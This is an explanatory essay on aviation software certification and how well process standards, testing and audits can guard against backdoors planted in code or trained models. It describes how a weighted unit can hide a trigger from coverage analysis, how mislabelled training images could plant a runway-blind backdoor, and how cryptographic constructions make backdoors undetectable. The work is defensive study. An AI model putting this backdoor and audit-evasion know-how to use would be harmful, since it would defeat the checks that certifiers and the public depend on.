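Holloway and Graydon found that the main argument in DO-178C is about correctness. If the system requirements include everything needed for safety, and the software meets those requirements, the software is safe enough. Whether the requirements do include everything needed depends on a separate safety process that DO-178C does not cover. Holloway and Graydon think some of the standard's critics have missed this dependence.

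A second argument gives reasons for confidence in the main argument's evidence. In a preliminary sorting, Holloway assigned 21 of the Level A objectives to the main argument and 36 to the confidence argument, and treated the other 14 as context. Structural coverage went into the confidence argument, because a program can be correct even if the tests skipped some of its lines. In the finished version, the researchers also put the low-level requirements in the confidence argument.

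The main argument needs only adequate high-level requirements and a program that satisfies them. A program with a hidden branch would appear to meet both conditions, because no test runs the branch. The objectives that would expose it, such as coverage and tracing from source code to requirements, all belong to the supporting argument. A manufacturer trying to save money might see these objectives as the obvious ones to cut, since the software could be correct without them.

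The researchers often could not find out why a given set of objectives was supposed to be sufficient. The committee's members had broadly agreed that nearly every objective was necessary, but they disagreed about the reasons, and even more about which levels each objective should apply to. Certified aircraft software has a good safety record, but Graydon and Holloway warn in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that if nobody knows why a standard works, a change that looks harmless might remove whatever was keeping people safe. This makes it awkward to extend the standard to trained models, because some of its objectives will have to be dropped.

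Every branch of the reconstructed argument ends in documents, such as test results and trace records. Holloway and Graydon found that the standard relies heavily on the integrity of these documents but doesn't consistently require anyone to demonstrate it. For instance, no objective directly requires the developer to show that the requirements are complete. That may be tolerable for honest mistakes, which independent checks have a fair chance of catching, but a malicious employee who could edit the coverage report would evade those checks much more easily. Graydon and Holloway point out that safety standards have traditionally left out security, so it is not surprising that DO-178C contains little about forged evidence.

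### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The reconstruction also contributed to an attempt to replace the long list of objectives with something shorter. The FAA backed work on three "Overarching Properties", which would form the basis of an optional alternative route to approval.

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers wrote down is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people actually want.
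- **Correctness:** the finished system does what the developers wrote down, under the conditions in which it can be expected to operate.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the written behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

An applicant would have to argue that the product has all three, and could choose the evidence for each.

Innocuity is the closest of the three to the absence of a backdoor. No requirement calls for the hidden branch in the reverser program, and its impact is clearly unacceptable. A check for correctness alone might miss the branch. If a requirement specifies when the reversers must open but not when they must stay shut, a program that also opens them on a secret signal still meets that requirement.

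Innocuity also avoids the need to prove that a flaw was deliberate, because it applies to unneeded parts regardless of who added them or why. A certifier could reject the hidden branch without accusing the programmer of anything.

Innocuity is not quite the same as having no backdoor. A secret function with harmless effects would be innocuous. And the programmer who invents a derived requirement for the maintenance code has technically made the branch a required part of the system. The intent property then fails, because nobody who flies the aircraft wants that behaviour. A certifier worried about sabotage would therefore need all three properties and would have to ask who wrote the requirements.

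### Why the method fails on a neural network

The program that runs a neural network is usually short and repetitive. In the simplest networks, it multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results, replaces negative totals with zero and passes the answers to the next layer. A team could write this program under DO-178C, trace each line to a requirement and reach full code coverage with a few inputs. But the weights determine what the network does, and the same program could run a network that recognises runways or one trained for an unrelated task.

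A planted behaviour would be in the weights. For example, one unit of a network could receive the 32 bits of the maintenance code, with a weight of +1 for each bit that is 1 in the secret number and −1 for each bit that is 0. The unit then subtracts one less than the number of 1s in the secret number, so the total is 1 if the code matches and zero or less for every other code. After the network replaces negative totals with zero, the unit responds to one code out of 4.3 billion.

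This unit does the same thing as the hidden branch, but coverage no longer reveals it. Every code goes through the same multiplications and the same sum. The instruction that replaces negative totals with zero does make a decision, but all the units share it, so ordinary inputs quickly produce both outcomes and the coverage report would show 100%.

Testers could count units instead of lines and investigate any unit that never responds during testing, which would catch this one. But a behaviour planted through training data would normally be spread across units that also respond to ordinary inputs. Even an idle unit is hard to judge, because it might hold a backdoor or it might recognise a rare, legitimate situation that the tests left out. With the reverser program, the analyst could settle the question by looking for the requirement, but a unit in a trained network has no requirement to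 look up.

Some large language models send each piece of text through only part of their weights, so a tester could find sections that never ran during testing. But those sections, like the rest of the weights, would not be linked to any requirements.

The aviation industry's committee on AI has identified the same problem. According to its presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), existing standards assume that humans design software for other humans to read and that the code can be traced to functional requirements. In machine learning, a machine produces the detailed design, and people cannot directly understand it or trace it to what the system is for.

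Innocuity is still a reasonable thing to ask of a trained model, but it is much harder to demonstrate. In flight software, the code that serves no requirement should be a small remainder that an analyst can examine piece by piece. A language model has no such remainder, because its specification is incomplete and its weights can't be divided into separate parts. Innocuity would have to apply to the model's behaviours instead of its parts, and a certifier would need some way to rule out harmful behaviours on inputs that nobody has tried. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* includes guarantees about the absence of "unintended function" in its list of challenges.

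### Learning assurance

Regulators have responded by examining the data and training that produced a model's weights, even if nobody can trace the weights themselves to requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls this learning assurance. The aim is to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the model performs as required, including on inputs it has not seen before.

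The developer starts by defining the conditions in which the system will operate. For a model that finds runways in camera images, these might include the types of runway, the weather, the time of day and the distance. The developer then writes requirements for the data, collects and labels images that cover those conditions, and sets some aside for testing. After training, the team tests the model on those images and checks how disturbances such as noise affect it. Engineers then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check it again, since the conversion can change its behaviour. Quality assurance and configuration control run throughout, much as they do under DO-178C.

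EASA (2026) says it looks at the whole process because requirements may not fully describe how a trained system behaves, and because a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning that produced it. It therefore relies heavily on process evidence for trained components, whereas certification under DO-178C could also use coverage and tracing, which are largely evidence about the code itself.

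The same steps would give some protection against a planted behaviour. Suppose an insider at the runway company adds 50 images to a training set of 100,000. Each shows a runway with an unusual marking but is labelled as containing no runway. Suppose also that 50 are enough to make the model ignore any runway with that marking. If reviewers check a random 2% of the labels, the chance that they see none of the 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. They will probably see at least one, but wrong labels are common, so a reviewer might correct it without investigating. If the company had checked every label and recorded who supplied each image, the insider would have had a much harder task.

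Testing on the images set aside would probably not reveal the backdoor, because none of them would have the marking. A statistical performance standard makes this problem worse. The committee's presentation treats safety in machine learning as performance at agreed thresholds, with some errors accepted. This is sensible for ordinary errors, which every trained model makes, but a model that fails only on a secret marking could comfortably beat the threshold. Even if a tester found one such failure, it would fall within the permitted number of errors.

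### The rules in late 2026

None of the main European texts on learning assurance is yet a finished set of rules for airborne use. In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper, which gives guidance on systems that assist people and systems that work with them. On 3 June 2026, it released a proposed third issue for a ten-week consultation. That issue adds more advanced automation and techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, where programmers write explicit rules.

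EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The trade outlet Avionics and Testing Innovations, in *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, EASA still described the first notice as a proposal.

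The industry standard has two names, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle and aerospace engineering, and EUROCAE set up the joint committee writing it in 2019. The committee first wrote a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explaining why existing standards can't reliably be used for AI. The first ballot on the draft standard ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, while a EUROCAE list gave the end of December 2026. The standard still appears to be a draft.

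The draft is deliberately limited to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also applies only up to Level C, so a manufacturer could not use it for a component whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The Level C limit offers some protection against sabotage as well as mistakes, because the rest of the aircraft has to be able to cope if the component fails. The protection is weaker if the safety engineers assumed that two components would not fail together, because two copies of the same model contain the same backdoor and one trigger could set off both.

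The August 2025 draft put information security, which includes deliberate implants, out of scope. The committee had approved an information security subgroup the month before, whose planned work included an analysis of what was missing.

EASA goes somewhat further. One of its guidance papers on machine learning covers information security in a separate section from learning assurance. In its September 2026 account, EASA also notes that cyber threats can affect AI systems and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they protected their datasets. Neither that account nor EASA's short summary of its 2025 proposal discusses an insider who plants a behaviour during training. The full specifications may have to address the problem in some form, because they respond to a part of the AI Act that requires high-risk systems to have measures against data and model poisoning, where appropriate.

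## How much testing a finished system can prove

DO-178C requires developers to test software thoroughly but not to show how rarely it will fail. Aviation regulators nevertheless expect any failure condition that could destroy an aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Rushby reconstructs the reasoning using a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and none should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each condition can occur at most about once in a billion hours.

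The most direct way to check such a figure is to run the software and count the failures. Two 1993 papers calculated how long that would take, and their results are a large part of the case for process evidence.

### What a run of passed tests shows

Suppose a program fails on a proportion *p* of the inputs it receives in use, and testers pick their inputs at random from the same mix. The program passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and all of *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

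After *n* passes and no failures, the testers can't conclude that *p* is zero. They can rule out values of *p* that would have made such a clean run very unlikely. By convention, 95% confidence means ruling out every value for which the chance of a clean run is below 5%. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

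*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Running 300 tests without a failure therefore supports a claim that the program fails less than once in 100 uses, and running 3,000 without a failure supports a claim of less than once in 1,000. Each tenfold reduction in the claimed failure rate requires ten times as many tests.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, testers need about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. That is 300 times the hours Rushby's whole fleet will fly in its lifetime.

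### Can anything shorten the tests?

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar figure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by asking how long testers would wait for the first failure. They took a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would still take 114 years to produce the first failure.

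Butler and Finelli then looked at two possible shortcuts. Developers normally fix each bug they find, so they might measure how fast the program improves and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, apparently because programmers find the same things difficult. To check whether a particular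 set of versions fails independently, engineers would have to wait for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can establish by experiment that software meets requirements this strict. They thought the industry could relax the requirements or give up on measuring whether software meets them, but found neither option very appealing.

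Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which treat a probability as a degree of belief that evidence can revise. In their analysis, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run for the same time again before its first failure. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for example, the observer should give even odds of another 1,000. Even odds of another billion hours require a billion hours without a failure first.

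An observer with a strong prior belief can do better, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. In one of their examples, an engineer wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. The engineer essentially has to believe the system has those odds before testing starts.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then available could validate such reliability in complex software. They were critical of aviation's approach, writing that because nobody could prove the required failure rate, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They preferred to design systems that don't need near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines, for instance, told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

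Computers have become much faster since then. Looking back in the newsletter article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that cheap simulation makes far longer tests feasible. They also objected to readers attributing a fixed numerical limit to them, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. But they thought their basic message still held, because once the number of tests stops being the obstacle, other doubts become the obstacle, such as whether the test equipment recognises a wrong answer.

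Developers can copy AI models and run them in parallel. Running three billion test prompts would be expensive, but not absurdly so. A person or a program would also have to judge every answer. For ordinary errors, chatbot buyers would presumably accept a failure rate far higher than aviation's. If accidents were the only worry, testing might be enough for many uses of AI.

### Tests against someone who chooses the input

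The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. This limit also applies to attacks, since a system under attack is in effect in a different environment.

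If a model with a backdoor passes three billion realistic tests, the bound is still correct, because fewer than one ordinary request in a billion will produce a failure. But an attacker who sends the trigger will make the model fail every time.

Testers could search for the trigger instead of imitating real use. If the trigger is a sequence of four tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁴, or 10²⁰, possible sequences. A laboratory that tried a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all. The same laboratory could try every possible maintenance code for the thrust-reverser program in under five seconds. Testers can save effort by packing many sequences into each prompt, but an attacker who adds a fifth token makes the search 100,000 times longer.

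This arithmetic assumes blind guessing, and examiners can do better. They can begin with likely triggers, such as unusual names or odd formatting. Some backdoors also respond to inputs that resemble the trigger. An examiner who has the weights can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a suspicious output, and follow those changes step by step. Researchers call this trigger inversion. So a large trigger space does not by itself show that a backdoor is safe from discovery. Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker can build a backdoor that defeats every method of examination, including methods nobody has invented yet.

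### What the undetectability theorems prove

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly wants to sell applicants a way to guarantee approval, for example by altering the last few digits of the amount they request. The bank will test the model before using it.

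Their most general result uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that overrides the model's normal decision whenever the small details of an application encode a valid signature, and otherwise leaves the decision unchanged. Anyone without the key who found an application on which the altered model and the original disagreed would in effect have forged a signature. Seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help in making a new one.

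This kind of backdoor can be added to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, assuming only that secure digital signatures exist. However, it is guaranteed to stay hidden only from examiners who test the model by giving it inputs. Someone who looks inside might notice the extra component, although Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that they still couldn't work out how to trigger it.

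In a stronger result, the bank can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The company runs the exact training algorithm the bank asked for on the data the bank supplied, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers that training starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows, can distinguish the resulting model from an honest one. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.

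The stronger result covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) later reported in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in one of the two constructions, an outsider without the key can manipulate the model at least as well as the key holder, so the backdoor gives its owner no advantage even though it is undetectable.

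The construction that Bogdanov and colleagues published in July 2026 gives the owner a very large advantage and works in networks with many layers. The first layer compresses the input by multiplying it by a large table of random numbers. In their demonstration with pictures of clothing, 784 pixel values become 256 numbers. The trainer picks a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and then draws the random table so that multiplying it by the pattern gives almost zero. Adding the pattern to any picture therefore hardly changes what the rest of the network receives, so the network gives nearly the same output for two different pictures. An attacker might use this to make a recognition system accept a false match.

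Here the undetectability is statistical. The weights of an honest network and a backdoored one follow almost the same probability distribution, so even an examiner with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing. An honest network very probably contains patterns like the secret one too, but nobody can find them efficiently if the standard assumptions hold, whereas the dishonest trainer already knows one. No examination of the finished network can show whether its trainer knows such a pattern, so evidence about this backdoor has to come from how the trainer generated the first layer.

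The theorem applies only when the random first layer stays fixed during training, the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. The gap between the two distributions is small but not zero. The backdoor only makes different inputs look alike, so it can't make a model write sabotaged code on command. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier construction that extends to language models, but it is far from practical, and even its honest models must contain deliberately scrambled programs.

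*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) points the other way. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, which mark whether each input counts as a trigger. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the trigger rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way either. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. The defender could reconstruct the backdoors that worked, and the models hadn't learned the rules that were too hard for the defender.

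So an insider who can only mislabel fine-tuning data can't protect a backdoor with a digital signature, while one who controls the random numbers or edits the weights might. Kaneko's result is less helpful to a certifier than to someone investigating an attack, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. A certifier examining a new model usually has none and doesn't know whether a backdoor exists.

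These theorems show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test can be reliable for every kind of model, though they don't show that a backdoor in a current commercial language model would be undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest some remedies that don't depend on detection. A customer can train the model further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but a signature-based backdoor can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can work if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are. To stop an attacker from rigging the random numbers used in training, the customer could supply them, or several parties could generate them jointly. This is a control on the process, like other ways of checking how a model was trained.

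### Combining an audit with process evidence

The reply to all this is that certifiers don't rely on tests alone. Rushby gives a simple inequality for combining the two kinds of evidence:

chance of failure ≤ chance that the software is imperfect × chance that it fails if it is imperfect

Process evidence helps estimate the first factor, the chance that the software is imperfect, and testing helps estimate the second, the chance that imperfect software fails on a given demand. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and typically ask for tests showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, which takes about 3,000 clean tests by the 3/*n* rule. If they accepted that careful development gives a 90% chance of perfect software, 300 clean tests would support the same overall claim. Aviation regulators in effect set the second factor to 1 and rely entirely on the first.

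With a backdoor, the second factor is close to 1 whatever the ordinary tests show, because the attacker can trigger the failure at will. A certifier therefore has to reduce the chance that a backdoor exists. Process evidence can do this, and so can a model audit, which checks the finished model specifically for implants.

Suppose that 1% of models like the one under review contain an implant, and that an audit catches 60% of implants and never raises a false alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a model with a clean audit still contains one:

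(0.01 × 0.4) / (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99) ≈ 0.4%

Now suppose that strong process evidence, such as vetted staff and a tamper-proof log of every change to the data, had already reduced the starting chance to 0.1%. The same audit then leaves about 0.04%. It may be easier to picture this with 10,000 models:

| | Starting chance 1% | Starting chance 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Models with an implant | 100 | 10 |
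| Implants the audit catches | 60 | 6 |
| Implants the audit misses | 40 | 4 |
| Models without an implant | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| Chance of an implant after a clean audit | 40 in 9,940, about 0.4% | 4 in 9,994, about 0.04% |

If process evidence makes a backdoor ten times less likely before the audit, a backdoor is also about ten times less likely after the model passes. Without that evidence, the audit would have to catch 96% of implants to lower the probability from 1% to 0.04%. A mediocre audit and a decent process can together give as much assurance as an excellent audit alone. False alarms barely affect this calculation, but they matter a great deal to developers whose clean models fail.

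The calculation depends on the 60% catch rate being accurate. Researchers estimate such rates by planting backdoors themselves and counting how many the auditors find, but a real attacker can study the audit and choose a backdoor that it misses. For the kind of backdoor Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the catch rate might be close to zero, and a clean audit would leave the chance of a backdoor at about 1%. A second audit helps only if it catches backdoors that the first one missed, much as extra versions of a program help only if they fail on different inputs.

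Process and audit evidence may also overlap, in which case process evidence still helps, but less than simple multiplication suggests. Good process controls stop careless insiders first, so the implants that get through probably come from skilled insiders, who are also better at evading audits. If the audit catches only 20% of the implants that survive strong controls, 8 of the 10 in the right-hand column remain, and the result is 0.08% instead of 0.04%.

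### Where the starting figure comes from

The 1% in the example is invented, and there is no agreed method for replacing it with a real number. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next attempt a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success. Ten successes out of ten give only 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure similarity between software projects.

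Eighteen years later, they were astonished that engineers still disagreed about how much reliability to claim for a system built according to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Aviation has the same problem. Rushby notes that a perfectly clean safety record would imply about a one-in-a-billion chance of imperfection for software built to the strictest level of DO-178C's predecessor. After allowing for known incidents and for the heavy testing that developers do anyway, he thinks the real figure may be only about one in 10,000. The two estimates for the same software differ by a factor of 100,000.

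There is much less evidence for AI models. Suppose auditors had examined 300 models with a method that never misses an implant, and had found none. The 3/*n* rule would then support an implant rate below 1%. If the method caught only 60% of implants, they would need 500 models with no implants found to support the same rate. That rate would be an average, and a model that writes code for a defence ministry is a far more attractive target than one that recommends films. The rate could also change once attackers learned that buyers trusted the certificate.

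Expert judgement will probably have to fill the gap. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider it inevitable in arguments about software, because people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true. A certifier could avoid some of this difficulty by publishing only how much the audit changes the odds of an implant. In the example, a clean result divides those odds by 2.5, whatever they were before, so a buyer who started at a 10% probability would end at about 4%. But the buyer would then have to choose the starting figure, usually knowing much less than the certifier about who had access to the training data.

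## Whether following a good process yields a good product

The calculation with 10,000 models assumed that good process evidence makes an implant ten times less likely. Hardly anyone disputes that careful work helps, but specialists in safety-critical software have argued for decades about how much it helps against ordinary defects. Evidence about those defects should be much easier to collect than evidence about sabotage.

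### The inductive gap

Engineers can predict how often a valve will fail because they have watched thousands of similar valves corrode and wear out. Software doesn't corrode or wear out. It fails in situations its developers handled wrongly, and it fails again whenever exactly the same situation returns. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, estimate that testing before release can generally demonstrate a failure rate of about one per 1,000 to 10,000 hours, far short of aviation's target of one per billion hours.

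Many standards replace a claim that nobody can prove with one that an assessor can check. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels. A continuously operating function at level 1 may fail dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours, and one at level 4 at most once in 100 million. The standard also sets out development methods for each level, which are more rigorous at higher levels. If the developer followed the level 4 methods, an assessor accepts the software for a level 4 function, although nobody has measured how often it fails.

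Habli and colleagues see a large "inductive gap" between complying with a standard and meeting the required failure rate. The rate describes how often the software will fail, while compliance describes how much confidence an assessor can have in the way people worked. Getting from one to the other takes an argument that the evidence from this process is enough for this particular function, and the standards leave that argument out. Habli and colleagues still give process evidence some credit, because a rigorous process is a good reason to trust the test results and proofs it produces. But trustworthy results can be about the wrong property. A disciplined team might prove that thrust reversers open within a second of landing and never test whether they stay shut in the air.

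In *Software Safety* (2001), McDermid had already asked whether anybody could show that risk falls as the level rises. Habli and colleagues quote his answer that the evidence did not support the assumption, though he admitted that his assessment was not conclusive. They also quote Felix Redmill, who wrote in 2000 that the methods assigned to each level came from value judgements about what a reasonable claim would need.

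In aviation, the limit for hazardous failure conditions is about once in ten million flight hours, a hundred times looser than the limit for catastrophic ones, so Level A software has to be about a hundred times more dependable than Level B software. Yet DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, had only one more objective at Level A than at Level B, plus more checks by a second person. Rushby calls this a conundrum, since the safety target is a failure rate and the higher levels only require more evidence that the code is correct. His solution is to connect the two through the probability that the software is perfect, which extra checking can plausibly raise. This makes the standard's logic coherent, but it doesn't show that such small additions make dangerous flaws a hundred times rarer.

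### Counting faults instead of methods

A standard could instead set a target for the product and let the developer decide how to meet it. SCSC Newsletter's *Software SILs* explores replacing the methods that IEC 61508 prescribes with limits on the number of dangerous faults in a program.

The limits follow from a short calculation. Suppose a fault causes *r* failures per hour, and engineers run the program for *T* hours and repair whatever fails. The chance that the fault stays hidden throughout is e^(−*rT*), so on average it contributes *r* × e^(−*rT*) failures per hour afterwards. A fault that fails often will almost certainly show itself during the *T* hours, and one that hardly ever fails does little harm later. The worst case lies in between, at *r* = 1/*T*, where the contribution is 1/(e*T*). A program that starts with *N* faults will therefore have, on average,

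failure rate ≤ *N*/(e*T*)

With *T* = 10,000 hours, level 1's limit of one failure in 100,000 hours gives *N* = 2.718 × 10,000/100,000, or about 0.27. *N* is the average number of dangerous faults per program across many similar programs. Since a faulty program has at least one such fault, at least 73% of the programs have none.

| Level | Dangerous failures allowed | Dangerous faults allowed, on average | Chance of having none |
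|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 0.27 | 73% |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 0.027 | 97% |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 0.0027 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

On these assumptions, the level 4 methods would have to leave about 1,000 times fewer dangerous faults than the level 1 methods. To check that, researchers would need fault counts from many projects at each level, and hardly anyone collects such counts across the industry.

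The formula does not help against an implant, because it assumes that a fault causes failures at the same rate in service as during the *T* hours of testing.

Others would keep the levels but accept more kinds of evidence. In his doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness* (2020), sponsored by a British defence laboratory, Standish warns that accepting only process evidence can rule out sound technical solutions. He built a tool that helps assessors score and combine different types of evidence, and found that a varied mixture could reach the same level of compliance as a full process-based approach. But he measured success by compliance, whose value is in dispute, and not by whether software accepted by either route fails less often.

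### The case for standards

The critics would like each product to have its own explicit safety argument, but the Nimrod had one that was worthless. Rushby mentions a wider concern about how far to trust certification based on safety cases, especially when parts of the system are new. A safety case may depend on a handful of authors and one reviewer, whereas a whole profession of engineers and assessors learns to apply a standard. British safety practice also requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and McDermid concludes that neither process evidence nor product evidence can readily show this for software.

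A standard may also have benefits that nobody wrote down. Rushby's example is MC/DC, the coverage measure for Level A. Its apparent purpose is thorough testing, but because the tests have to come from the requirements and still exercise every branch of the code, it also forces developers to write very detailed requirements. A manufacturer that replaced MC/DC with another thorough testing method could lose this benefit without noticing, along with the coverage gap that would expose the hidden branch in the thrust-reverser program.

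The argument is weaker for a new standard, because a committee writing rules for trained models would have no unnoticed benefits to preserve. Rushby also accepts that standards change slowly, and that one set of rules can be too strict for some parts of a system and too lax for others.

### Thirty years of airliner software

The main evidence that a process standard can work is the safety record of airliners. Twenty-two years after DO-178B appeared, Daniels wrote in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) that he knew of no public experimental data on whether the standard was effective. But no accident in passenger service that destroyed an aircraft had been blamed on a software failure, which he found both comforting and surprising.

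Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, extend the record to nearly 30 years and count 27,012 commercial jets in service. If each jet flew 3,000 hours a year, as in Rushby's example, the fleet would fly a billion hours in about twelve years. Daniels and Tudor conclude that meeting the objectives of DO-178B or DO-178C has been enough for the software side of certification.

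Their claim is narrower than it first appears. It covers accidents in which the software failed to implement its requirements correctly. In several accidents the software did what its requirements said, and the requirements were unsafe:

- In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway. The thrust reversers and ground spoilers opened late, because a requirement allowed them to open only when both main landing gear legs were carrying weight.
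- In São Paulo in 2007, another A320 overran. One of its reversers was out of order, and the pilot pulled only the other lever into reverse. The requirements did not allow either reverser to open unless both levers were at idle or in reverse.
- In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the airflow failed. A system called MCAS responded by pushing the nose down as far as its requirements told it to.

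Before the 737 MAX crashes, Rushby concluded from incident reports and anecdotes that essentially all flight software failures come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. If so, developers who follow DO-178C reliably write code that matches its requirements, but they are less reliable at noticing when those requirements are wrong.

A planted behaviour could enter through the code or through the requirements. A programmer who adds a hidden branch must get past the checks that code matches its requirements, which have an excellent record, while an insider who slips in a harmful requirement faces the weaker checks on the requirements themselves. A trained model has no detailed requirements for its developers to match, so the checks with the best record can do little.

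Even when code matches its requirements, the record does not show that following the standard caused the match. Graydon and Holloway suggest that developers who follow the standard may be careful people who would write safe software anyway. Several participants at a workshop they organised in 2014 thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe systems without the standards. Researchers can't easily test this because nearly all airliner software goes through the same process, leaving no obvious comparison group.

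Rushby lists other possible causes. Only a few companies make aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a culture of safety. Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers, which makes it less likely that a problem between two systems will go unnoticed. He found the flaws behind some incidents so egregious that he wondered how they had got through DO-178B, and he worried about companies sending the work to places without the same tradition. If that tradition has contributed more to safety than the standard has, a new industry that copied only the standard would miss the more important cause.

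A long record without faults is also weak evidence that a product will keep working when its circumstances change. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run without a fault for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and fail the next day.

### What analysts found in the C-130J's code

Researchers could examine finished code to find out whether a process leaves fewer flaws. Andy German, who led a group of software and safety engineers at the British defence company QinetiQ, reported one such attempt in 2003 in CrossTalk, an American journal of defence software. Analysts had examined avionics programs of between 3,000 and 300,000 lines, including flight controls, engine controls and anti-skid brakes. They used static analysis, which studies code without running it, and recorded every anomaly they found.

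The anomaly rates were very high. The worst program, written in C, had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Programs in Ada, a language designed for defence work, averaged 25 per thousand. The best hand-written code had four per thousand and was in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada whose tools can prove certain properties of a program. About 1% of all the anomalies had safety implications, so a 100,000-line program at the Ada average would have 2,500 anomalies, about 25 of them relevant to safety.

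German also compared software written to Levels A and B and found no discernible difference. He took this as evidence against relying on tests, because Level A requires MC/DC and Level B does not. He also reported surprising amounts of dead code, which can never run, at both levels. If all this held for certified software, it would be damaging, because a hidden branch might survive coverage analysis as easily as the dead code did.

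Daniels (2019), who had led one of the analysis teams in about 1996, disagreed in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. He explained that the data came from the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. The schedule was tight, so the analysts worked while the software was still in development, and most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B's verification process.

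This largely invalidates the comparison between the levels. Code that had not yet gone through Level A's extra testing and checking would look much the same at both levels, even if those steps were very effective. The same applies to the dead code, since the developers had not yet done the analysis meant to find it.

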